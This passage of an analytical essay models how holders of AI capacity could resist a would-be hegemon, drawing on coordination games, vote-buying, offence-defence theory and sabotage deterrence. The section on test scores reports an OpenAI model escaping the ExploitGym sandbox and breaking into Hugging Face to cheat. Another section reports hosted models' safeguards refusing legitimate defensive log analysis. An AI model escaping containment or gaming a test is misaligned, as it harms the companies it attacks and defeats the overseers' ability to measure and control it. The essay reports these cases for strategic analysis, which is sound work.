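If public estimates of θ have a standard error of 0.1, for example, private estimates need a standard error of about 0.025 or less. Holders' private estimates may not be this precise, because much of what holders know about each other's AI is public, including chip sales, prices and test scores. Then 1 − *c* no longer determines the outcome. A large state could persuade holders that the others will join by publicly calling for resistance, or that nobody will by publicly surrendering.

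A failed attempt can make the next one less likely. In a model by Angeletos and colleagues, people can attack a regime repeatedly. If it survives the first attack, they learn that it is stronger than the cutoff below which it would have fallen. They become more pessimistic, and nobody attacks again until new information arrives. A premature boycott of an AI supplier could therefore do more harm than waiting, provided the supplier isn't growing stronger in the meantime.

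### When the would-be hegemon distorts the evidence

In Edmond's model, a regime can spend resources to look stronger than it is, and this can work even though citizens know that regimes do it. Regimes weaker than 1 − *c* fall without this distortion, and fewer fall with it once citizens' information is precise enough. As precision increases without limit, every regime that would not collapse on its own survives, even if *c* is close to 0.

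This happens because precise reports give nearly everyone the same estimate, so a regime just below the cutoff needs only a small exaggeration to push almost all estimates above it. Citizens cannot subtract the exaggeration, because regimes of different strengths exaggerate by different amounts and nobody knows which kind they face. If citizens could pool their information and act as one, they would work out the regime's true strength, and any regime weaker than 1 would fall. This is a reason for AI holders to evaluate a would-be hegemon's systems jointly and agree beforehand how to respond to the results.

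In Edmond's model, when information is already plentiful, more of it helps the regime, but making it more reliable hurts the regime. For the same percentage change, reliability has twice the effect of quantity. He cites radio in Nazi Germany, where the government subsidised cheap sets and controlled the broadcasts. By 1939, 70 per cent of households had a set. AI holders could end up in a similar position if they all relied on the would-be hegemon's models to assess how strong it was. Evidence from field studies is mixed on whether newer technologies help protesters more than governments.

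A would-be hegemon may prefer to look weak, however. The regime in Edmond's model already rules, so it exaggerates its strength to discourage revolt. An AI developer or state still gaining power might instead hide its best systems until its strength exceeds 1 − *c*. Resistance would then fail because holders saw no need for it until too late, which is a different problem from the one Edmond analyses.

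### What changes for states and firms

Global games usually involve many small players, none of whom affects the outcome alone, but a few states and cloud companies are much larger. If one holder controls twenty of the seventy units of capacity, its decision to resist could meet many smaller holders' thresholds at once, and its refusal could leave them with no realistic chance of success.

Unlike the players in these models, states can also make binding promises by signing treaties. A *conditional commitment*, which binds only if specified others also act, would let everyone in Granovetter's second crowd join without anyone having to go first. Competition law may prevent firms from making such commitments.

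Large numbers may protect opponents less when a would-be hegemon uses AI to punish them. Granovetter's rioters are safer in a big crowd because each is less likely to be arrested, but an AI supplier can suspend seventy accounts almost as easily as one. The supplier would still lose seventy customers' payments, so numbers would give some protection against a firm that needs the revenue. A government that uses AI to identify and fine protesters would have less to lose.

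Strength also changes over time. If *c* is 0.3 and the would-be hegemon's strength grows from 0.6 to 0.75 while holders negotiate, they miss the chance to stop it.

The global-game models also assume that everyone wants resistance to succeed. But some AI holders may expect to do well under the would-be hegemon, and the hegemon can pay others to stay out. Neither common knowledge nor an agreed line would bring these holders into the coalition.

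## Models of divide and rule: buying off enough members

A would-be hegemon only has to keep enough members out of the coalition against it, not compensate everyone it would harm. If a coalition has *n* potential members and needs *m* of them to succeed, it fails once *n* − *m* + 1 stay out. For example, if any 40 of 70 holders could stop a would-be hegemon, it needs 31 to stand aside.

A *side payment* is a benefit that the would-be hegemon gives a member for staying out of the coalition or leaving it. How much a member asks for depends on whether it is *pivotal*, meaning that its choice decides whether the coalition succeeds. A pivotal member that accepts a side payment gives up its freedom, so it will want full compensation. A member that expects the same outcome whatever it does may stay out or leave for almost nothing.

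### Exclusive contracts

Economists studied this problem in markets where a monopolist asks customers to sign contracts not to buy from its rivals. Chicago School scholars had argued that such contracts could not be profitable. They reasoned that a monopoly price costs customers more than it earns the monopolist, so the monopolist could not afford to compensate them for giving up a cheaper rival.

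In *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) replied with an example in which there are a hundred customers and a rival must serve fifteen of them to produce efficiently. The monopolist then needs only 86 signatures to keep the rival out. A customer who expects the others to sign also expects that no rival will appear, so it loses nothing by signing. The Chicago argument still holds if the rival could survive on a single customer, because any customer could bring the rival in by refusing to sign.

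A new frontier developer has to recover a large training cost, so it probably resembles the rival that needs fifteen customers. A leading developer could keep it out by signing up most of the large buyers. It could also target suppliers. Rasmusen and colleagues cite an American case in which the aluminium maker Alcoa had power companies promise not to supply its competitors.

The economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston (2000) corrected parts of this model. If the monopolist must offer every customer the same terms, exclusion depends on customers failing to coordinate. If it can offer some customers more than others, it can fully compensate just enough of them and exclude the rival even when customers coordinate well. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley welcomed the correction in a reply also titled *Naked Exclusion* (1998) and agreed that the high price of such contracts normally makes them unprofitable.

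### Buying two of three members

Suppose any two of Canada, Japan and South Korea can stop a would-be hegemon by resisting. If it became dominant, it would gain 8 and each of them would lose 5. If the three decided as one, they would never sell, because their total loss of 15 is more than the would-be hegemon would pay. To succeed, it needs two of them to stay out. If it tries to buy two at once, each knows that its refusal would save the coalition, so each asks for 5, and the total of 10 is more than the 8 the would-be hegemon would gain.

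Now suppose the would-be hegemon approaches Canada, then Japan, then South Korea, and each gives a public and final answer. We can solve this by starting with South Korea's decision and working backward.

- **South Korea:** If exactly one of the others has signed, South Korea is pivotal. The would-be hegemon will pay it 5 in order to gain 8.
- **Japan:** If Canada has signed, Japan knows that its refusal would only send the money to South Korea, so it signs for almost nothing. If Canada has refused, the would-be hegemon would have to pay both Japan and South Korea, which costs too much, so it gives up.
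- **Canada:** Canada can therefore end the attempt by refusing, and it asks for 5.

The would-be hegemon pays Canada 5 and Japan almost nothing, after which South Korea's answer no longer matters. In total, it pays about 5 to impose 15 of harm.

Buying off enough members costs less when dominance is worth more. If dominance is worth 11, the would-be hegemon would still buy Japan and South Korea for 10 even if Canada refused. Canada then gains nothing by refusing, so it too signs for almost nothing. This may be the more realistic case, because AI dominance could be worth a great deal.

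Both results assume that the would-be hegemon makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. Rasmusen and colleagues warn that crucial customers could otherwise demand the monopolist's whole profit. Canada, for instance, could hold out for nearly 8.

### Paying only for decisive choices

A buyer may not need to approach members in turn. Dal Bó (2007) showed that an outsider can control a committee's vote at no cost if it can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2004), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a property developer who wants three neighbours to sell their shared green land on terrible terms.

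In the three-country example, the would-be hegemon would promise each government 0.01 for staying out, plus another 5 if that government's choice turns out to be decisive. Each government then faces these payoffs:

| What the other two do | It resists | It stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Both resist | 0 | 0.01 |
| One resists | 0 | 0.01 (loses 5, receives 5.01) |
| Neither resists | −5 | −4.99 |

Staying out is slightly better in every row, so all three governments stay out. No single choice is decisive, so the would-be hegemon pays 0.03 in total. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because each government would still gain by breaking a non-binding promise to resist. Dal Bó proves that this kind of offer works on a committee of any size unless the buyer needs every vote. So the would-be hegemon would have to compensate all three governments if any one of them could stop it by resisting.

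Simpler offers can achieve part of this. In an example from *Buying voters* (2024), each of three committee members would lose some amount between 0 and 1 if a proposal passed, and only that member knows how much. A bribe of slightly more than 8/27 (about 0.296) to each, or 8/9 (about 0.89) in total, ensures that all three accept, even if some would lose nearly 1. Bribing more members makes each one's vote less likely to decide the outcome, so each will accept a smaller bribe. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* finds a similar tactic in testimony about the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who apparently tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the others.

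### Threats, timing and secrecy

A member compares what it gets by staying out with what it gets by resisting. A reward of 5 for staying out and a punishment of 5 for resisting shift this comparison by the same amount. But the would-be hegemon has to hand over the reward when the member complies, whereas it doesn't have to carry out a threat that works.

*Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) models citizens who must cooperate to remove a ruler who steals from them. The ruler can punish whoever proposes his removal and reward those whose help the proposer needs. For example, he might take 8 from each of two groups. If one group calls for his removal, he takes 18 from it, gives the other group its 8 back and adds 1. The second group then gains 9 by staying loyal but only 8 by removing him. Neither group dares to call for his removal first, so he keeps taking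 8 from both, and an outside observer would see no bribes or punishments. An AI supplier could likewise announce that it will cut off the first government to organise a boycott and give that government's computing time to the others.

Divide-and-rule tactics can exploit either of two problems that already make resistance difficult. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2010) classifies these tactics using two games. In a stag hunt, which is a coordination problem, a divider can spread distrust. In a repeated prisoners' dilemma, each member is tempted by a short-run gain from defecting, and a divider can increase the temptation.

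The form of the offers also matters. A buyer that approaches members one at a time can use each signature to lower the next price. Unequal offers let it pay Canada in full without paying the others as much. Secret offers stop members from warning each other or making a counter-offer. So do offers that expire before customers have time to talk, which Rasmusen and colleagues call exploding offers.

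But secrecy can also hurt the buyer. Japan accepts a low payment only because it knows Canada has signed. *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2016) found that unequal offers fail to exclude a rival if customers cannot see each other's offers, at least under two standard assumptions about how customers interpret an unexpected offer. A would-be hegemon might therefore do best to negotiate in secret but publicise each signature.

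### What a would-be hegemon could pay with

| Payment | What the member gets | Whether the payer can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Early model access | A frontier system months before others have it | Yes, by closing the account |
| Cheap computing power | Time in the payer's data centres at a low price | Yes, by closing the account |
| Chips | Hardware in the member's own data centres | Mostly no, though it can stop new deliveries |
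| Security guarantee | Help against cyberattacks or a hostile neighbour | Yes, by not helping when the attack comes |
| Exemption | Relief from export controls or usage rules that still bind others | Yes, by changing the rules |

Tiered access to frontier systems in 2026 already gives suppliers a way to treat customers differently, whether or not they mean to divide them.

Access to AI could make side payments very cheap. If the would-be hegemon spends 1 to supply access worth 5 to a government, it can compensate all three governments for the full 15 of harm by spending only 3. It then doesn't need to approach them in a particular order. Chips cost more to give away, and they strengthen a member that might later change its mind.

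The would-be hegemon may be able to win over a country by privately rewarding the officials who make the decision, without compensating the whole country, because those officials bear only a small part of the harm. The state of Qin, for example, bribed its rivals' ministers.

### Keeping members from selling

If the three governments sign a binding treaty with a penalty for leaving before any offer arrives, each becomes more expensive to buy off. Suppose a government that breaks the treaty loses 2 whether or not the coalition survives. Buying the members in turn now costs 9, because Canada asks for 7 and Japan for 2, and the would-be hegemon gains only 8. Dal Bó's kind of offer would still work, since it only has to cover three penalties of 2, or 6 in total. With a penalty of 3, both methods would cost more than 8.

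The hard part is making a defector pay the penalty, because if its departure destroys the coalition, nobody may be left to collect. A deposit held by a neutral party would be safer than a promise to pay later. Voters can also impose the penalty. In Dal Bó's model, a committee is more expensive to buy when its members answer to constituents who punish a bad vote even if it didn't change the outcome. This works only if the constituents can recognise a bad vote.

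Members could also agree to divide any side payment equally. To leave Canada with 5, the would-be hegemon would then have to pay 15. But early access and exemptions are hard to divide, and members may hide what they receive. A rule that only requires equal offers is weaker. In the experiments in *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier 2009), communication between buyers reduced exclusion when the seller had to treat them equally. But such a rule wouldn't stop Dal Bó's offer, which is already the same for everyone. Sharing payments wouldn't stop it either, because the would-be hegemon never expects to pay the bonus for a decisive choice and so can raise it.

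The coalition can instead outbid the would-be hegemon. Canada can get at most 8 for signing, which leaves it 3 better off after the harm. Japan and South Korea would lose 10 between them, so they can afford to pay Canada slightly more than 3 to stay. Once Canada is committed, the would-be hegemon has to buy both of the others and can't afford to. But Japan and South Korea would each rather the other paid Canada, and each has a reason to threaten to leave so that it gets compensation too.

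Making offers public helps most before anyone accepts. Publishing only accepted offers would help the buyer. Members could promise to disclose every offer and wait thirty days before answering, which would defeat offers with short deadlines and give the other members time to respond.

If members' choices are secret and the buyer can see only whether the coalition succeeded, it cannot reward decisive choices separately, and Dal Bó finds that it must again fully compensate two of the three members. But an AI supplier knows which customers have cancelled their contracts. Secrecy would also make it harder to punish defectors, and would deprive members of the common knowledge they need to coordinate.

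### Promises that nobody can enforce

All these purchases are harder if the would-be hegemon has to pay after it wins. Dal Bó assumes that the buyer keeps its promises, citing a big corporation that deals with one legislature after another and wants a reputation for keeping its word. An actor about to become a hegemon has much less reason to care about its reputation, because it will soon need nobody's cooperation and nobody will be able to make it pay. Promising more doesn't help, since an actor that plans to break its promise can promise any amount. Members who foresee this will accept only payments they can keep, such as money or chips delivered in advance.

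The same doubt affects payments that the would-be hegemon never expects to make. Japan signs cheaply because it believes South Korea would otherwise get 5. If only advance payments count, the would-be hegemon needs 5 for Canada and another 5 in reserve to make that belief reasonable, so it must have 10 available to spend 5. Dal Bó's offer is even more vulnerable to this doubt. If exactly two governments stayed out, both would be decisive and the would-be hegemon would owe them about 10 for a prize worth 8, so it would want to default. A government that expects this does better to resist whenever its choice is decisive, so the coalition has a chance again.

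Distrust of a would-be hegemon's promises protects a coalition best if dominance would be sudden and complete, the members can see it coming, and the would-be hegemon cannot pay enough in advance. It helps much less if dominance comes gradually. A state or firm that will depend on others for years, for example for chipmaking equipment or revenue, has a reason to keep its word, so its promises are more believable than those of an actor on the verge of total control. Members may also fail to see that a deal brings dominance closer, or care more about the next election than about what happens afterwards. A member that already considers dominance inevitable will sign for a small payment today, because an immediate payment requires no trust.

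The would-be hegemon could make its promises more credible by giving members control of something it will still need, such as a chip factory. But they could also use that control to constrain the hegemon.

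## Contest models and capability tests: many weaker AI systems against one stronger

The models of free riding, coordination and bribery assume that enough holders acting together could stop the would-be hegemon. Whether they could depends on how strength adds up in a conflict and on how hard it is to attack. If each holder can defend itself alone, the holders don't need a coalition, and it matters much less if some free ride or sell out.

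### Defending alone

The *offence-defence balance* is how much capacity an attacker needs to overcome a given amount of defence. In the earlier example, the leader has 30 units of AI capacity and the seventy holders have one unit each. If an attacker needs 40 units to overcome one unit of defence, the leader cannot defeat even one holder. If it needs 3 units, the leader can defeat any ten holders at once. If it also loses little capacity in each victory, it can then move on to the next ten, so the holders need each other.

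The political scientist Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article made the offence-defence balance central to the study of international relations, divided it into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar an opponent spends on attack. The second is whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to wait. Jervis argued that small states can hold off large ones when defence has the advantage. When attack has the advantage, wars are short, so states must find allies in advance.

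States can misjudge the balance between offence and defence, however. Before 1914, European governments expected quick victories and formed semi-permanent alliances, but trenches and machine guns then gave defence an overwhelming advantage. Britain concluded that defence would keep this advantage and felt less need for close allies, until Germany broke through in 1940. AI holders that overestimate their own defences might likewise neglect to build a coalition.

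AI probably has no single offence-defence balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use the phrase for the likelihood of attack, the damage it does, the scope for coercion and the effort involved. It argues that asking which side has the advantage is probably not very useful, because the aim should be to help defence in either case. But someone deciding whether to form a coalition needs to know whether the leader can overcome a lone holder.

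Whether weaker AI systems can challenge a stronger one may depend on the field. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that some uses of AI may favour attack even when the defender has the better system and runs it on a larger scale. Its example is a very capable protein model that cannot easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. In such a field, a weak holder could threaten a hegemon, but every holder could also threaten everyone else.

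Moderate improvements in defence may not help much either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They fare worst when attack has an intermediate advantage, because deterrence is then expensive and the wars that still happen are large. When attack has a stronger advantage, wars are more likely but shorter and cheaper.

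### When both sides invest more

AI may make both attack and defence cheaper, so the balance could shift even if neither side gains on the other in spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled this for cyberattacks. Their model has a fixed number of software flaws, *N*. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the attacker can expect to have

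*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

usable flaws. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two rarely find the same ones. With enough effort, the defender benefits instead, because it eventually finds them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for ground invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps in a long front where the attacker can concentrate its forces, but a large enough army can cover the whole front.

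Missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern. If each interceptor hits half the time and the defender fires two at every incoming missile, a quarter of the missiles get through, or 2.5 out of 10 and 25 out of 100. Damage therefore grows as both sides add missiles. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover around a target and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

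The cyber model can also show what holders gain by defending together. Suppose all seventy holders use the same software, which has 100 flaws, and that the leader finds 30 of them and each holder finds one.

| How the holders search | Different flaws each holder can patch | Flaws the leader can use |
|---|---|---|
| They keep their discoveries to themselves | 1 | 29.7 |
| They share discoveries but search at random | 50.5 | 14.8 |
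| They share discoveries and divide up the search | 70 | 9 |

Sharing reports of software flaws halves the leader's opportunities, and dividing up the work reduces them further. This is an easy form of collective action, because a holder loses little by reporting a flaw that it also wants the software's maker to fix.

If all seventy holders run the same AI tool and it keeps finding the same flaw, together they know little more than one of them would. But Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defence improves if attacker and defender tend to find the same flaws, which they think optimised tools may make more likely. So the holders would ideally use different tools that together find every flaw the leader's tool finds.

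The leader will still have some opportunities to attack as long as developers write new code with new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that this long-run advantage also assumes organisations will invest in defence. Many hospitals and small firms may not, which would leave them at a disadvantage against any attacker that does invest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that software for detecting vulnerabilities may also help attackers exploit them, so defensive research can shift the balance unpredictably.

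### Deterrence by a single holder

A holder that cannot block an attack may still be able to punish it. Nuclear weapons are the best-known case. Neither superpower could defend itself against the other's missiles, but each kept a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to destroy the attacker.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for this. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the other side's weapons, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of the attempt. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

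[*I* + (1 − π) × *D*] / π.

With *D* at 1,000 and *I* at 10, a strike that is 95 per cent likely to succeed is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 63, while at 5 per cent the prize must exceed 19,200. A state whose submarines can survive an attack can therefore deter one without allies.

Nuclear deterrence gives much less protection to AI holders that lack nuclear weapons. A nuclear state may not risk its own destruction for them, and a threat of nuclear war is not a believable response to gradual economic dependence. A would-be hegemon could gain control of most countries' software and payments without giving a nuclear state a reason to fire.

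*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no equivalent of the second strike. If the leader controlled its AGI, it would dominate the follower in every domain, and if it lost control, both would be ruined. The paper assumes the leader's complete domination rather than deriving it. A follower's nuclear-armed submarines would still deter the leader after it finished its AGI, unless it could find or disable them.

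A rival could also intervene earlier. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will sabotage any rival's project that threatens to achieve superintelligence and with it a monopoly on power. They could start with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none should attempt a monopoly. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM relies mainly on making the project fail, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. One state with good spies and hackers might then protect everyone, which would make resistance a best-shot good and let the other holders free ride.

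The most detailed criticism comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that the saboteur would not know when to act. Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at the use of thousands of AIs to do AI research without humans, which he expects would take months and be visible. MIRI replies that the process might be faster, and that developers automate their research gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the line. A model built to write software also gets better at AI research, whatever its developer intended. Inspections would make the line easier to monitor, but under MAIM states would obtain them by threatening sabotage, and that threat is weak until the saboteur can see what its rival is doing.

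MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. If a model is damaged, developers can restore a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those within its reach. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both countries carried on more slowly. A delay may not persuade a government to give up if it expects to gain world dominance or to lose its independence to a rival. The saboteur would then have to threaten targets beyond AI, which would raise the risk of war.

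In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add that a state may not know who sabotaged it. Other critics worry more about what happens if states do act. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues, in reply to the critics, that powerful states would see a rival's sole control of superintelligence as a threat to their existence because they could not trust any promise about its use. That is a good reason to think they would be willing to take risks, but it does not show that their sabotage would succeed. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which are easier to see and to hit.

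Neither side has yet set out the clear threats that deterrence needs. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still called the lack of a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI a significant gap.

Sabotage that only delays the leader could still help a coalition that needs time to form. But the leader can also sabotage the coalition. A joint model built by ten middle powers would be an obvious target, and the leader would probably have better hackers.

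### A weaker model under the defender's control

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The attacker then stole credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to pick out suspicious signals, detected the intrusion.

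Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the attacker had done. It first tried leading closed models through their developers' commercial services. The services' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. With it, the company reconstructed the attack and identified the stolen credentials in hours instead of days, without sending any of this data outside. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, stresses that American safeguards led the company to use a Chinese model.

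Hugging Face credits the open-weight model with the analysis, but the company's staff closed the original hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. Unlike most holders, a technology company also has the chips and engineers to run a large model at short notice. Still, the case supports part of the argument for spreading AI. A holder may get more help from a weaker model that it controls than from a stronger one whose owner decides how it may be used. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an attack, though it says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. A holder would need its own model even more if the attacker were the company that supplied the stronger one.

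### Fighting together or one at a time

If no holder can defend itself or deter the leader alone, the holders have to match it together. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War how much it matters whether they fight at the same time. In his model, each unit destroys enemy units at a constant rate, so each side's losses depend on how many opponents are firing at it. For two forces *A* and *B* with equally good units,

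d*A*/d*t* = −*kB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*kA*.

It follows that *A*² − *B*² stays constant throughout the battle, so the larger force wins and has √(*A*² − *B*²) units left. Under this *square law*, a force twice as large is four times as strong.

A leader with 100 units that fights three forces of 50 one after another has about 87 units left after the first battle, 71 after the second and 50 after the third. If it fights all three at once, it loses to their combined 150, and the coalition has about 112 left. If the other two join forces only after the first has fallen, they have 100 against the leader's 87 and still win with 50 left. If the third force waits until the second has also fallen, it loses.

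The effect is more extreme with seventy small holders of one unit each. A leader with 30 units defeats them all if it meets them one at a time, and still has 28.8 units left. If they combine, they defeat the leader and keep 63 of their 70 units. Better technology could make up for the leader's smaller numbers only if each of its units were more than 5.4 times as effective as each of theirs.

The square law assumes that every unit can fire at every enemy unit. If units instead fight one on one, each side loses one unit for every unit it destroys, and Lanchester's *linear law* applies.

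| Leader of 100 against three forces of 50 | One at a time | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Square law | The leader wins and keeps 50 | The coalition wins and keeps 112 |
| Linear law | The leader destroys two forces and is itself destroyed | The coalition wins and keeps 50 |

Under the linear law, the holders lose nothing by fighting separately, so the case for a coalition depends on which law is more accurate.

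Isolated holders might fare even worse in a conflict between AI systems than the square law implies. If the leader finds a flaw in common software, it can attack one holder after another until somebody patches the flaw, so it may lose almost nothing in each victory. It might also take over the victim's chips and come out of each fight stronger, which never happens in Lanchester's model. The holders could not mass their forces at one point as an army does, but they could warn each other quickly, so that the leader's first victory exposed the method it needed for the second. In a contest for customers, neither law has much to do with who wins.

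### Many attempts by a weaker system

A weaker system can also make up for lower quality by trying the same task repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 |
| 2% | 35 | 114 |
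| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 |
| 0% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

By trying repeatedly, a system that succeeds 2 per cent of the time can match the single attempt of one that succeeds half the time, and it does so more cheaply if each attempt costs a fiftieth as much. The stronger system can repeat its attempts too, so the weaker one never overtakes it this way with an equal number of attempts. But catching up is enough for a task that only has to succeed once, such as finding a proof or designing a working vaccine.

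The calculation assumes that failures are independent. A 2 per cent success rate could also mean that the system always solves two problems in a hundred and never solves the other 98. In that case, thirty-five attempts would solve no more problems than one attempt. Using different models would help if each could solve problems that the others could not, but seventy holders using the same open-weight model would all fail on the same problems.

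The holders also need to recognise a correct answer. A thousand attempts with a 2 per cent success rate produce about 20 correct answers and 980 wrong ones. A check that accepts every correct answer and 2 per cent of the wrong ones accepts about 20 of each, so about half the accepted answers are wrong. Voting cannot replace such a check when most attempts fail. On a yes-or-no question, a majority of 71 independent systems is right about 96 per cent of the time if each system is right 60 per cent of the time, but only about 4 per cent of the time if each is right 40 per cent of the time. If the systems all make the same mistakes, the majority is no better than a single system.

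Long tasks widen the gap between weak and strong systems. If a task has ten steps and a system gets each right half the time, one full run in 1,024 succeeds on average, and the system needs about 710 runs for an even chance of at least one success. If it can check each step and repeat it before going on, it finishes after an average of only 20 single-step attempts. Dividing a job among many agents also has limits. If a fifth of the work must be done in sequence, no number of agents can finish the job more than five times as fast as one.

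In a conflict, failed attempts can also alert the defender. If each failure carries a 5 per cent chance that the defender notices and permanently shuts the attacker out, a system that succeeds on 2 per cent of its attempts has only a 29 per cent chance of getting in before it is shut out, however many attempts it makes. A system that succeeds on half its attempts has a 95 per cent chance. Good detection therefore removes much of what a weak attacker gains from persistence, which protects holders from each other and from criminals more than from the leader. If the coalition is the attacker, for example trying to disable the leader's data centres, detection limits its gains from persistence in the same way.

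### Many systems or one

The holders could instead pool their computing power to train one stronger system. Seventy separate training runs would produce seventy weak models that had learned much the same things, but one joint run on all 70 units could in principle produce a better model than the leader can with 30. Joint training would be the only way for the coalition to do tasks at which its existing systems never succeed.

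The technical difficulty is that the chips are in different places. In ordinary training, chips exchange their results after every step, over the fast connections inside a data centre. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and would take about 27 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If a training step takes ten seconds, sites that exchanged the whole model after every step would spend less than 1 per cent of their time training, compared with about three-quarters if they exchanged it every 500 steps. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the joint model may learn less from the same amount of computing. Each site also has to hold a complete copy of the model or else exchange data even more often, which excludes the smallest holders.

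Faster connections and compression make it easier to train a model across many sites, and slow connections hinder some kinds of training much less than others. When a model learns by attempting problems, many sites can generate and check attempts separately and send only the useful ones to a centre that updates the model. A coalition could also avoid linking distant sites by putting all its chips in one data centre, but its members would then have to trust the host country, and a saboteur would have a single target.

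Running existing open-weight models requires no such trust and no agreement on who pays. Holders can start at once, and nobody can stop the others by leaving. A sensible coalition might use the models it has for defence and for work it can check, while pooling chips to train a joint model for the few abilities those models lack. Once it had trained the joint model, it could give every member a copy, so the loss of one site would no longer matter much.

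The seventy-to-thirty advantage is only an example. If an American government became the would-be hegemon and commanded the 72 per cent of recently supplied AI computing power that Epoch AI places in the United States, the rest of the world would have 28 units against its 72. Under the square law, the government could defeat that combined force and have 66 units left. A coalition against a single American company would be in a much stronger position, because the other American cloud companies could join it.

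### From test scores to real conflict

Most evidence about what AI systems can do comes from tests in which nobody is trying to stop them. A test of hacking ability, for example, might give the agent unlimited attempts against a computer no one is watching. As the 5 per cent example shows, a score from such a test can greatly overstate a weak system's chances against an alert defender. It would overstate a strong system's chances much less.

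Tests can also miss abilities. The programmer Simon Willison traces the attack on Hugging Face to ExploitGym, a set of tests published in May 2026 that measure whether AI agents can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. An OpenAI model broke out of the test's closed environment, then broke into Hugging Face to cheat. The test's results alone would have shown how many exercises the model completed, but not that it could attack a real company.

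A score also doesn't measure whether a holder could use the model when it mattered. Willison argues that unequal access to models is making it harder to secure software. Safeguards kept Hugging Face from using closed models for one job. In a conflict with their supplier, holders might lose access to closed models altogether, so a realistic test of a coalition would have to begin by switching off every system that the would-be hegemon controls.

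## Growth models: how long a coalition has to act

The contest calculations kept both sides' strength fixed. If the leader starts with 30 units against the others' 70 but doubles its strength every six months while they double theirs every year, it catches up in about 15 months. How long a coalition has to act therefore depends on growth rates, and especially on whether a lead in AI makes faster growth possible.

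### How AI progress could feed on itself

AI has *increasing returns* if being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. AI systems can do some of the research that produces better AI systems. Better systems also bring in revenue, which buys more chips, and their users generate data for training the next ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models all three of these feedback loops.

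The research loop could be the fastest, because software can improve without new factories. In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked when software progress would keep accelerating if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if

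*r* > 1.

More efficient software lets the same chips do more research, but the remaining improvements are harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If *r* is 2, the next doublings take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and efficiency would become infinite after 41 months, though in practice it would reach some physical limit first. If *r* is 0.5, the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months, and progress slows. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) found some evidence of increasing returns, but that evidence rests on weak data and badly specified models.

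### Whether the loop sustains itself today

People still do much of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues use a condition that also covers partial automation. Progress accelerates without any additional people or chips if

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI ability > 1.

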